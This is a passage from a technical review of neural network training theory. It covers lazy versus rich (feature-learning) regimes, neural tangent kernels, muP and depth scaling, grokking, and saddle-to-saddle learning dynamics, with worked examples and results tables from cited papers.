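The eigenvalues depend on both the architecture and the data. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, found a simple approximate formula for kernels that don't change when we rotate all the inputs together. The NTKs of fully connected networks are of this kind. The eigenfunctions are close to polynomials in the data's principal components, the directions along which the inputs vary most. For a polynomial with degree a₁ in the first component, a₂ in the second and so on, the eigenvalue is roughly

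λ = c_p · γ₁^(a₁) · γ₂^(a₂) · …

Here γᵢ is the variance of the data along component i, and p is the total degree. The network's depth and nonlinearity enter through the numbers c_p, which come from the kernel.

Suppose that γ₁ = 0.1, γ₂ = 0.01 and every c_p is 1. A linear function of the first component then has eigenvalue 0.1. A linear function of the second component and a quadratic function of the first both have eigenvalue 0.01, and the product of the two components has eigenvalue 0.001. So here a quadratic function of the component that varies more is as easy to learn as a linear function of the one that varies less. "Low degree first" is a fair summary only if we compare functions of the same components.

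Karkada and colleagues used the formula to predict learning curves, which show test error against the number of training examples. Earlier researchers had derived equations that turn eigenvalues into average test error, but using them required computing the eigenvalues numerically from a large kernel matrix. The formula requires only the covariance of the inputs and how the target splits into polynomials. The predictions matched kernel regression well on CIFAR-5m (a much larger set of CIFAR-like images), photographs of house numbers and ImageNet. They gave the actual number of examples needed to learn particular polynomials of ImageNet images, not just how that number scales.

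The formula has been proven only for Gaussian data, in limits where the kernel varies slowly compared with the spread of the data. It fails when the kernel is too narrow. For the ReLU NTK, it also becomes less accurate when the data vary in only a few directions. Oddly, it works better on complicated images than on simple data. The fit worsens from CIFAR to house numbers to MNIST to tables of measurements, as the individual components of the data look less and less Gaussian.

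Some of this carries over to networks that do learn features. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks in the rich regime on one polynomial at a time, and the kernel eigenvalues correctly predicted which polynomials took longer to learn. But the training time grew like 1/√λ instead of 1/λ, so a hundredfold gap in eigenvalue meant training took only about ten times as many steps. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) reports similarly that, across a varied set of tasks, a target's alignment with the NTK at initialization is a good guide to which tasks are harder for real networks. The kernel thus seems to predict which tasks are harder more reliably than how much harder they are.

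### Networks against their own kernels

If wide networks were lazy in practice, a trained network and its infinite-width kernel should perform about equally well. Arora and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by computing the kernels of convolutional networks exactly. They turned off batch normalization, data augmentation and other common additions to training, and gave the finite networks 1,024 channels per layer. Half of the networks used global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions in the image before the output layer.

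| Layers | Network | Its kernel | Network with pooling | Its kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The kernels were more accurate than the networks at three layers but less accurate at eleven and beyond. Depth raised the accuracy of the networks without pooling by almost 16 points but did not improve the accuracy of the corresponding kernels. Still, the kernel accuracy of 77% was about ten points higher than that of any earlier fixed kernel on this dataset, so fixed features can work well if the architecture suits the data.

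Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) found a much larger gap in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They forced standard image classifiers into the lazy regime by multiplying the output by a very large constant. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of VGG-11, a convolutional network, fell from 89.7% to 61.7%, and the accuracy of a residual network fell from 91.0% to 56.7%.

These figures exaggerate how much accuracy fixed features lose, because the lazy networks had not fitted their training data, reaching training accuracies of only 61% and 55%. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) had the same problem in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*. After more than ten million steps, their linearized network with pooling was still below 90% on the training set and reached about 70% on the test set, which is worse than its exact kernel. Pooling widens the spread between large and small eigenvalues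 by a factor of about 1,024, the number of pixel positions, and gradient descent slows down accordingly. Solving the kernel regression directly avoids this problem, so it is a fairer test of what fixed features can do.

In that fairer comparison, the 2020 study found no general winner. Kernels of fully connected networks beat the finite networks, even after the researchers tuned the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the stopping time. Averaging the predictions of several networks closed the gap, which suggests that the single networks lost mainly because of their random starting weights. With pooling, the finite networks won, although careful preprocessing of the images brought the kernel to within one or two points. The best kernel for each type of architecture reached the following accuracies:

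| Architecture | NTK | Kernel for training only the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 61.5% | 62.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 70.5% | 73.2% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 83.7% | 84.8% |

In the right-hand column, the NTK did slightly worse than the kernel for training only the last layer, even though the NTK describes a network in which every layer trains. If no layer learns new features, training the lower layers mostly just replaces one fixed kernel with another, which need not be better.

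Kernels have improved since then. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) reports 91.2% on CIFAR-10, a record for a pure kernel method at the time, after expanding the training set twentyfold with altered copies of the images. Accuracy on one small dataset is therefore weak evidence that a network needs to learn features. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) offer stronger evidence in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They computed the NTK of real networks during training and found that it kept changing through most of the run. The networks also improved faster than their initial kernels as the data grew.

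### What a fixed kernel leaves out

The NTK of an infinitely wide network is fixed before the network sees any data. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, makes the same point about the corresponding Bayesian networks, arguing that a network whose kernel depends only on the architecture and its settings cannot learn a representation. The labels do not affect the kernel, so the data influence which functions are easy to learn only through the distribution of the inputs.

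For example, suppose the inputs have 1,000 independent coordinates of equal variance, and the target is a cubic function of the first coordinate alone. By the formula of Karkada and colleagues, this cubic has the same eigenvalue as all the other polynomial terms of degree three, of which there are about 167 million. The kernel can't learn to ignore the other 999 coordinates, however clearly the labels show that only the first matters. *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022) describes the general limitation that, for inputs on a sphere, the NTK does no better than a polynomial kernel and cannot adapt to a target that depends on only a few directions.

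A fixed kernel can also fail to use structure in the architecture. In a convolutional network, shifting the image shifts the hidden activations by the same amount. Without pooling, this property has no effect on the output of an infinitely wide network. When Lee and colleagues shifted the test images, a wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one. A narrow one, trained with a penalty on large weights, lost much less accuracy.

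The linear picture may still describe some stages of training well, and Simon and colleagues point to evidence that it does so for language model fine-tuning. But mechanistic interpretability would find little in a fully lazy network, because the hidden activations stay almost the same as they were at random initialization, and what the network has learned about the task is spread over a huge number of tiny weight changes that noticeably affect the output only in combination.

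## What decides whether a network learns new features?

A network stays lazy if it can fit its training data before its features change much. This depends largely on scale, meaning the size of the initial weights and outputs compared with the targets, how that size is split between layers, and how it changes as the network gets wider or deeper. This answer is incomplete, and Telgarsky's *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory* lists necessary and sufficient conditions for feature learning as an open problem. But in simple models we can calculate exactly how the outcome depends on scale, and similar calculations have produced practical rules for training large language models.

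### The output-scale argument

A very wide network is lazy because many tiny weight changes add up to a large change in its output. Chizat and colleagues showed that a narrow network can be lazy too. If its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large constant α, the output reaches the targets after the weights move by an amount of order 1/α, so the gradients that define the neural tangent kernel barely change.

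A model with one weight shows the effect. Suppose f(x) = α(w² − 1)x, and training starts at w = 1 and stops when f(1) = 1. The final weight then satisfies w² = 1 + 1/α.

| Multiplier α | Final weight | Final kernel divided by initial kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 11 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.005 | 1.01 |

We can estimate laziness in advance from the slope of the output (how fast it changes with the weights) and its curvature (how fast the slope changes). To close a gap d between the initial output and the target, the weights must move by about d/slope. This changes the slope by curvature × d/slope, which as a fraction of the slope is

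κ = d × curvature / slope²

Training is lazy if κ is much smaller than 1, although it can also be lazy when κ is large. In the example, κ = 1/(2α), which is 0.005 when α is 100. The initial output has to be small for a large α to make κ small, since otherwise a large α also widens the gap between the initial output and the target. Chizat and colleagues therefore subtracted the initial output, or paired each neuron with a copy of opposite sign. In a homogeneous network, larger initial weights have the same effect as a larger α.

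Simon and colleagues reproduced a demonstration of this from the original work by training a "student" network with 200 hidden ReLU neurons to imitate a "teacher" network with three, on inputs with two coordinates. With a multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grew a great deal and clustered around the teacher's three directions, which are the features that generated the data. The student did not find these features when the multiplier was 30, because its weights barely moved even though the loss fell.

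In a harder version with 100 input coordinates, 1,000 examples and 50 student neurons, Chizat and colleagues found that the test loss rose as they increased the initial weights, until it matched that of the linearized network. They also measured the share of ReLU units in an image classifier that were active on the same inputs before and after training. In their widened networks with a multiplier of 10⁷, this share averaged 100%, so the trained units were still active on the same inputs as at random initialization.

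### A case we can solve exactly

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, found a model in which we can follow the whole transition from lazy to rich training. They wrote each weight βᵢ of a linear model as a difference of two squares:

f(x) = Σ (uᵢ² − vᵢ²) xᵢ

The model can represent the same functions as linear regression, but it behaves like a small two-layer network in which each hidden unit receives one input. Every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same value s, so the output starts at zero.

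For one example with error r = f(x) − y, gradient flow gives

duᵢ/dt = −2r xᵢ uᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2r xᵢ vᵢ

Each number changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. The weights are therefore always of the form

βᵢ = 2s² sinh(c xᵢ)

where sinh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2 and c rises from zero until the model fits the example. For x = (1, 2) and y = 5, the results are:

| Initial scale s | Final weights (β₁, β₂) | Growth of u₂ |
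|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.5% |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 56% |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 16-fold |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 158-fold |

With a large initial scale, a small c is enough. For small values, sinh(c xᵢ) is close to c xᵢ, so the weights are proportional to the inputs and training ends at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. With a tiny scale, c has to be large. Sinh then grows exponentially, so the second weight becomes far larger than the first, although its input is only twice as large. The weights approach (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

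The better answer depends on the true rule behind the data. A small scale finds that rule if it is y = 2.5x₂, and a large scale finds it if it is y = x₁ + 2x₂.

Woodworth and colleagues proved that for any dataset the model manages to fit, gradient flow selects the solution that minimizes Σ q(βᵢ/s²), where

q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

This function is close to z²/4 when z is small and grows like |z| log|z| when z is large, so it changes gradually from a penalty on squares to one on absolute values. Because it depends only on the ratio βᵢ/s², multiplying the targets by 100 has the same effect as dividing the initial scale s by 10.

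The lazy limit is much easier to reach than the rich one. A moderately large s gives nearly the smallest Euclidean norm, but on some problems s must be exponentially small to give nearly the smallest sum of absolute values. For example, if we change the input to (1, 1.1), the second coordinate has only a slight advantage. The first weight is zero in the rich limit, but it is still 1.30 at s = 0.01 and 0.30 at s = 0.000001. Deeper models, which use cubes or higher powers instead of squares, approach the rich limit much faster.

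The relative sizes of the initial weights affect where training ends in the lazy regime but not in the rich limit. If u₁ and v₁ start twice as large as u₂ and v₂, training on the original example ends at (2.5, 1.25) instead of (1, 2) when the overall scale is large, but still approaches (0, 2.5) when the scale is tiny.

In ordinary linear regression, gradient flow converges to the solution closest to the starting weights. Woodworth and colleagues calculated the corresponding solution for this model, the one whose u and v lie closest to their starting values, and found that it differs from the gradient flow solution at intermediate scales. It also approaches the smallest sum of absolute values at a far larger s than the gradient flow solution does. The distance the weights travel is therefore only a rough guide to what the model learns.

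A small initialization scale also makes training harder, because the gradient almost vanishes when all the weights are near zero. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest scale at which the network still generalizes. In their experiments with deep ReLU networks, standard initializations were close to the edge of the lazy regime, which may be why they work well.

### How the layers share the scale

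Two networks can start with the same output scale and still learn differently, because one has large weights in its first layer and the other in its second. Consider one hidden neuron without a ReLU, f(x) = a(w·x), where w is its vector of incoming weights and a is its outgoing weight. If r is again the error on an example, gradient flow gives

da/dt = −r (w·x) and dw/dt = −r a x

It follows that a² and ‖w‖² both change at the rate −2r a(w·x), so their difference never changes:

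δ = a² − ‖w‖²

The same law holds for each hidden neuron in a two-layer ReLU network without biases. If the layers have different learning rates, the conserved quantity becomes η_w a² − η_a‖w‖², so changing a layer's learning rate has a similar effect to changing the initial size of its weights.

The law determines which of several equivalent networks training reaches. In the one-dimensional copying network, any pair of weights with product 1 is correct. Gradient flow from (0.01, 0.01) keeps δ = 0 and ends at (1, 1), while gradient flow from (10, 0) keeps δ = 100 and ends near (10, 0.1).

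Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved the one-neuron model exactly and found three kinds of behaviour:

| Start | Value of δ | What happens in the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Large and positive | w turns quickly, but a² dominates the kernel and hardly changes, so training is lazy |
| Balanced | Zero | From a small start, w first turns towards the solution, then both layers grow, so training is rich |
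| Downstream | Large and negative | a quickly fits what it can with w in its initial direction, then w turns slowly, so feature learning comes late |

A ReLU changes the upstream case because the direction of w determines which inputs activate the neuron. A short vector can turn with little movement. One of length 0.01 can turn through a right angle by moving 0.014, while one of length 1 has to move 1.4. Neurons in an upstream ReLU network can therefore switch quickly to different inputs while all the weights stay near their starting values. Training is then rich, and faster than from a balanced start, so a network whose weights have barely moved is not necessarily lazy.

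In a student–teacher experiment with 100 input coordinates, Kunin and colleagues got the lowest test loss from an upstream initialization with a small overall scale. They also varied how fast the first layer of a convolutional image classifier learned relative to the other layers, which made its filters more or less likely to become edge detectors. The balance between layers can therefore affect how easy the early features are to interpret.

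The conservation law is exact only for gradient flow, since finite steps and the noise in SGD break it. For instance, when the copying network learns from noisy examples, SGD eventually brings its two layers into balance. The theory for nonlinear networks covers only one hidden layer. Kunin and colleagues' experiments with deeper networks suggest that the effect of relative scale is more general, but they don't give an exact boundary between lazy and rich training.

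### Two limits of infinite width

The usual scaling makes infinitely wide networks lazy, but a small change to it keeps them rich. In the earlier example with m hidden units, f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aⱼbⱼx, the weights changed by about 5% at width 100 but only 0.5% at width 10,000.

If we replace the factor 1/√m with 1/m, the units' contributions must add up to m instead of √m, so each unit must change by an amount that doesn't depend on the width. The weights change by 36% to 55% and the kernel by 41%, whether the network has 100 hidden units or 10,000. The gradients are also smaller, so the learning rate must grow in proportion to m to keep training equally fast.

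Chizat and colleagues showed that a two-layer network with output multiplier α(m) becomes lazy at large width m if m × α(m) grows without bound. This result assumes that the hidden units have independent random weights and an average initial output of zero. A multiplier of 1/√m meets the condition, and 1/m is the borderline case that fails it. In their experiments with 100-dimensional inputs, wide networks generalized poorly with 1/√m but kept test error fairly close to zero with 1/m.

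The factor 1/m gives the mean-field limit. With infinitely many neurons, we can describe the network by the distribution of their weights instead of tracking each neuron. A differential equation governs how this distribution moves during training. The output is zero at the start but changes by a finite amount at each step.

For deeper networks, *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) considers a large family of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width. It proves that every rule with a stable and nontrivial limit gives either feature learning or a kernel method, but never both. The standard rules give a kernel method. The paper also introduces the maximal update parameterization (muP), which makes every layer's features change as much as possible without making the network unstable.

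### muP and learning-rate transfer

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, explain muP with a single training step. Take a network f(x) = Σ VⱼUⱼx with m hidden units, where the input weights Uⱼ start at about 1 and the output weights Vⱼ at about 1/√m. A step with learning rate 1 replaces V with V + gU and U with U + gV, where the number g depends on the error and the input but not on the width. The main changes in the output per unit of x are therefore gΣUⱼ², which is about gm, and gΣVⱼ², which is about g. For m = 10,000 and g = 0.1, the sizes are as follows:

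| Scaling | Output change from training V | Output change from training U | Typical change in an input weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, learning rate 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Standard, learning rate 1/m | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 |
| muP | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the standard scaling, a wide network's output becomes very large after one training step. A lower learning rate prevents this, but then the input weights hardly change and the hidden features stay as they were. The two layers therefore need different learning rates. For a network of width m, muP starts the output weights at about 1/m and uses a learning rate proportional to m for the input weights and 1/m for the output weights. Both layers then contribute equally to the change in the output, and each input weight changes by about a tenth of its size at any width.

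The full rules for a network with hidden layers of width m are:

| Quantity | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance | 1/(number of inputs) | 1/m | 1/m² |
| SGD learning rate | Proportional to m | Constant | Proportional to 1/m |
| Adam learning rate | Constant | Proportional to 1/m | Proportional to 1/m |

In the standard parameterization, the output weights have variance 1/m and all the learning rates stay constant. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also need a change to their attention layers, which compare pairs of vectors of length d by a dot product. muP divides this dot product by d instead of the usual √d, because the vectors become correlated during training and their dot product then grows like d.

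Under muP, each layer changes by an amount that doesn't depend on width, so a given learning rate has about the same effect in a narrow network as in a wide one. Developers can therefore tune the learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one. Yang and colleagues first tested this on image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over this range with standard scaling, but stayed the same with muP.

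They then tuned BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, by trying 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once, and the settings it found gave a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings. When they copied settings between the same two sizes without muP, training diverged.

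Tensor Programs V chose hyperparameters for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 by searching on a model 168 times smaller, using 7% of the compute of the full training run. The resulting model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. The rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention and lower numerical precision, so the BERT result is better evidence for the method.

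Settings that control overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights during training), depend on the amount of data as well as the model's size, and they don't transfer well from small models to large ones. The small model also has to be wide enough, which meant a width of about 256 in these experiments. Yang and colleagues point out that, as width grows, the best learning rate settles while the loss is still improving, and they had no theory of why.

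### Depth

A similar choice arises when we add layers. In a transformer or residual network, each block adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream. To keep the total from growing with the number of blocks L, we can shrink each contribution by a power of L:

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + L^(−p) F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

The two main candidates are p = ½ and p = 1. At initialization, the blocks' contributions point in random directions and partly cancel, so their total grows only like √L, and a factor of 1/√L keeps it stable. But training moves the blocks in a coordinated way, so their changes add up like L, and each block's change can be no larger than about 1/L if the total is to stay stable.

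Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Don't be lazy* that p = ½ makes each block of a residual network lazy as the number of blocks, L, grows. A block's initial contribution is of order L^(−p) and training changes it by an amount of order 1/L, so the relative change is of order L^(p − 1). With p = ½, the relative change is about a tenth at 100 blocks and keeps shrinking with depth, so each block behaves like its linearization even if the residual stream as a whole changes a lot. With p = 1, the relative change does not shrink.

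Dey and colleagues combined p = 1 with matching rules for the optimizer and named the result CompleteP. They trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers, and only with CompleteP did the best learning rate and initial weight scale stay the same at every depth. Earlier work had argued that no value of p would allow this. For models with about 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that convert words to and from vectors, they found the following validation losses:

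| Scaling | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 |
|---|---|---|
| muP, no depth scaling | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| p = ½ | 2.326 | 2.417 |
| CompleteP (p = 1) | 2.286 | 2.330 |

Dey and colleagues estimate that CompleteP needs 11.8% less computation than muP to reach the same performance at 32 layers, and 34.4% less at 179. However, this reduction doesn't show that richer feature learning caused the improvement. All the scalings used settings tuned on a two-layer model, and Dey and colleagues attribute the growing gap to muP's settings becoming less suitable as depth increases. The argument about lazy blocks explains why settings might fail to transfer, but they describe it as a heuristic. Simon and colleagues think it is still unclear which of the two infinite-depth limits is more important to study.

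### Grokking as late feature learning

A network can also start lazy and become rich much later. This may explain grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. In the standard example, a small network memorizes examples of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and much later starts to get new examples right. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the network first fits the data with its initial features, as a kernel method would, and then, when the training loss is already low, learns features that generalize.

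We can reproduce this in the model with weights uᵢ² − vᵢ² by adding weight decay, which makes every u and v also shrink at a small rate λ. The equations then give

βᵢ = 2(s e^(−λt))² sinh(c xᵢ)

This is the earlier solution with an initial scale that shrinks over time. Suppose s = 10, λ = 0.001, and the true rule is y = 2.5x₂. The model fits the training example x = (1, 2), y = 5 almost at once and then drifts through the solutions in the earlier table, from lazy to rich.

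| Time | Error on the training example | Output at (1, 0), where 0 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | Below 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 2,300 | Below 0.001 | 0.92 |
| 4,600 | Below 0.001 | 0.16 |
| 6,900 | Below 0.001 | 0.02 |

The model takes about two million times as long to generalize as to fit the example. If it starts with s = 0.01 instead, it generalizes as soon as it fits the example. Without weight decay, it stays at (1, 2) forever.

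Larger networks can grok without weight decay, but the transition then tends to be much later and less sharp, according to *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025). The paper analyses training as a fast phase that approaches the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift among solutions that fit the data, towards the one characteristic of the rich regime. In a related 2023 theory by Lyu, Jin and colleagues, implicit bias, weight decay or both eventually pull the network away from the kernel solution.

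Kumar and colleagues give three conditions for grokking:

- The network starts in the lazy regime.
- The top eigenvectors of its initial kernel are poorly aligned with the labels, so the kernel solution generalizes badly.
- The dataset is large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that the test loss falls together with the training loss.

They found evidence that the lazy-to-rich transition can control grokking in networks trained on handwritten digits, in one-layer transformers and in student–teacher networks. The most persuasive tests deliberately change the scale. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) lists several changes that remove the delay before generalization, including smaller initial weights, a smaller output multiplier and larger targets. By the output-scale argument, each of these should make training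 richer. Kunin and colleagues also shortened the delay in modular arithmetic by shrinking only the initial embedding weights of a one-layer transformer. These weights make up less than 6% of its parameters and form the first layer, so shrinking them creates an upstream start.

A rival explanation attributes grokking to the overall size of the weights, or weight norm. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that the two are widely correlated but that it is unclear whether one causes the other. In some experiments, generalization improved suddenly while training was unstable and the norm rose rapidly, whereas in the example above the norm falls. The scaling tests also count against an explanation based on initial weight size alone, since a smaller output multiplier removes the delay without changing the initial weights. But the two explanations overlap,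 because shrinking the weights is one way to push a network out of the lazy regime.

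## In what order does a network learn?

A lazy network fits slowly varying functions first because of its fixed kernel, and its loss falls smoothly. But when training starts from small weights, the loss often stays almost flat for a long time, drops suddenly as the network learns one part of the task, and then flattens again. Even a linear network with one hidden layer behaves this way, and we can solve it exactly.

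### One mode at a time

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies networks of the form f(x) = W₂W₁x. These networks can represent only linear functions, but their training is nonlinear because the two weight matrices multiply each other.

Suppose such a network has to learn the properties of a horse, a mouse, an oak and a daisy. Each input is a list of four numbers, with a 1 in the item's position and 0 elsewhere. Four of the five outputs, such as whether the item moves and whether it eats, are +1 for the animals and −1 for the plants. The fifth is size, which is +½ for the horse and the oak and −½ for the mouse and the daisy.

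A singular value decomposition splits this dataset into two modes. Each mode links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how much of the data the link accounts for. The animal–plant mode has strength 4 and the size mode has strength 1.

Let b and c be a mode's weights in the first and second layers, so that the network currently reproduces the mode with strength a = bc. Gradient flow on the squared loss gives

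db/dt = c(s − a) and dc/dt = b(s − a)

If b and c start equal, they stay equal, and

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

At first a grows in proportion to its own size, and then it levels off at s, which makes an S-shaped curve. Starting from a₀, it reaches half of its final strength at time

t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s)

With a₀ = 0.001, this takes 1.04 time units for the animal–plant mode and 3.45 for the size mode. At time 1.04 the size mode has reached only 0.8% of its final strength. For a while, the network therefore separates animals from plants correctly but gives all four items almost the same size.

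The order comes from the second layer of weights. In ordinary linear regression on the same data, each mode follows da/dt = s − a, so both modes reach half strength at time 0.69. With two layers, the initial scale controls how far apart the modes are:

| Initial strength a₀ | Half strength, animal–plant mode | Half strength, size mode | Share of the size mode learned when the animal–plant mode is at 90% |
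|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 1.10 | 32% |
| 0.001 | 1.04 | 3.45 | 1.4% |
| 0.000001 | 1.90 | 6.91 | 0.008% |

With smaller initial weights, a mode's rapid growth starts later but takes just as long. The animal–plant mode takes about 0.55 time units to go from 10% to 90% of its final strength with any of these starting values.

The formula is exact only under several assumptions:

- The inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
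- The initial weights are aligned with the data, so that each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer and does not interact with the others.
- The two layers are balanced, with b = c.
- Training follows gradient flow.

Small random weights approximately meet the second and third assumptions, because they grow fastest along the strongest modes and the conserved difference b² − c² starts tiny. Saxe and colleagues checked this with 32 items whose 1,000 properties came from a branching tree. Linear networks with small random weights followed the predicted curves fairly well, with some delay because the modes compete. Networks with the S-shaped tanh activation did too, although Saxe and colleagues expected that agreement to depend on the problem.

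In tree-structured data, the strongest modes correspond to the broadest distinctions. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), later work by Saxe and others used deep linear networks to reproduce several features of how children learn concepts, including the progression from broad to finer categories.

### Why the loss falls in steps

In the example with four items, the loss is ½(4 − a₁)² + ½(1 − a₂)², where a₁ and a₂ are the current strengths of the two modes. The loss starts near 8.5, drops to about 0.5 when the network learns the first mode, and stays there until the second mode grows.

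Each flat stretch, or plateau, comes from a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. The point where all weights are zero is a saddle, because the gradient for each layer contains the other layer's weights as a factor. When training starts nearby, the loss stays almost flat while the tiny weights grow exponentially. Once the animal–plant mode fits the data, its gradient vanishes, and the gradient for the size mode is still tiny because its weights are tiny. The network is then near a second saddle. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Training doesn't get stuck permanently in these linear networks, because every point with zero gradient that isn't a global minimum is a saddle.

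The rank of a matrix is the number of modes with nonzero strength. Here the rank of W₂W₁ is effectively 0 on the first plateau, 1 on the second and 2 at the end. A network that starts from small weights thus reaches low-rank solutions first, and training ends there if one of them fits the data. This tendency is called the low-rank bias. Simon and colleagues list other things that strengthen it, including more layers, noisier gradients and penalties on large weights. They also mention a hypothesis that the bias helps generalization by separating signal from noise. That would work when the noise lies mostly in the weak modes, but a weak mode can also carry something we care about, like size in the example.

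Something similar happens in deep ReLU networks, at least at the start. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies the directions in which gradient descent can leave the saddle at zero. In the best of these directions, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other (twice as large at layer 16), so deeper layers are closer to rank one.

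### Low rank or small norm?

An earlier, rival view was that the bias minimizes a fixed score. In 2017 Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that a two-layer linear network with tiny initial weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Low-rank matrices often have a small nuclear norm, so the two descriptions are hard to tell apart in many experiments.

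They disagree on some very small problems. Suppose we know three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix and train the network to reproduce them:

| Top left (unknown) | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 and 0 | 2.5 | 1 |

The first row has the smallest possible nuclear norm. But gradient flow from tiny weights grows a single mode first, and a rank-one matrix can fit all three known entries. The error disappears before a second mode grows, so training ends near the second row.

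Later work therefore favoured what Li and colleagues in 2020 called greedy low-rank learning, in which the network raises its rank by one only when it can no longer reduce the error at its current rank. This explains the outcome by the path that training takes, whereas the nuclear norm depends only on the endpoint. There is still no general proof, even for fully connected linear networks. For these networks with correlated inputs, the exact sequence of ranks, loss levels and times is a conjecture that agrees well with simulations.

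### Alternating gradient flows

That conjecture comes from Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, who extended the greedy picture to two-layer networks with nonlinear neurons. Their procedure, called AGF, approximates gradient flow from very small weights. All neurons start out dormant, meaning that their weights are too small to affect the output noticeably. AGF then repeats two steps:

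1. Each dormant neuron turns and grows separately, in the direction that increases its utility. The utility is the average, over the data, of the neuron's output times the remaining error, with the neuron's weights scaled to length one. This step ends when the first dormant neuron grows to length one.
2. That neuron becomes active, and all the active neurons train together until the loss stops falling. The remaining error has now changed, so the dormant neurons have new utilities.

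The first step produces a plateau, and the second produces a drop. We can treat the dormant neurons separately because neurons affect one another only through the remaining error, which the dormant ones barely change.

In the earlier example, x = (1, 2) and y = 5. Suppose each of the model's two weights is a product of two trainable numbers. Each weight's maximum utility is then half the size of its gradient, or 2.5 for the first weight and 5 for the second. The second weight activates first and grows to 2.5, which fits the example without the first weight. No error remains, so AGF stops at (0, 2.5), the solution that the rich regime approaches as the initial scale shrinks. Kunin and colleagues proved that AGF and gradient flow agree in that limit for models of this type.

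They also applied AGF to modular addition, the standard task for studying grokking. They encoded each number as a shifted copy of a fixed pattern of 20 values, made of three waves with Fourier coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. A network with 18 hidden neurons and a squared activation learned the waves in that order, and its neurons split into one group per wave. The formula for the loss gives plateaus at 6.56, 1.56 and 0.31 before the loss reaches zero. In the more usual encoding, which has a single 1 and is otherwise 0, all the waves have equal coefficients, so we can't use the coefficients to predict which wave the network learns first.

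AGF covers only two-layer networks, and nobody has proved in general that it matches gradient flow. Loss curves are also often smooth in practice. Kunin and colleagues suggest that a smooth curve may be the sum of many small drops. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test on a large model.

### Neurons, kernels and attention heads

A theory of learning order needs a definition of "simple" that applies beyond linear networks. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) measure simplicity by the number of units a network effectively uses. A unit is a hidden neuron in a fully connected layer, a filter in a convolutional layer, or an attention head in a transformer. A function is therefore simple for a ReLU network if it has few kinks, and for an attention layer if it needs few heads.

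The argument has three parts. First, if a narrow network has a point where its gradient is zero, a wider network has a matching point, for example with the extra units set to zero. The matching point is typically a saddle, since the wider network can reach a lower loss. Second, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so a wide network can keep behaving like a narrow one as it moves between saddles. Third, some mechanism must make one unit, or one direction shared by all units, grow well before the others.

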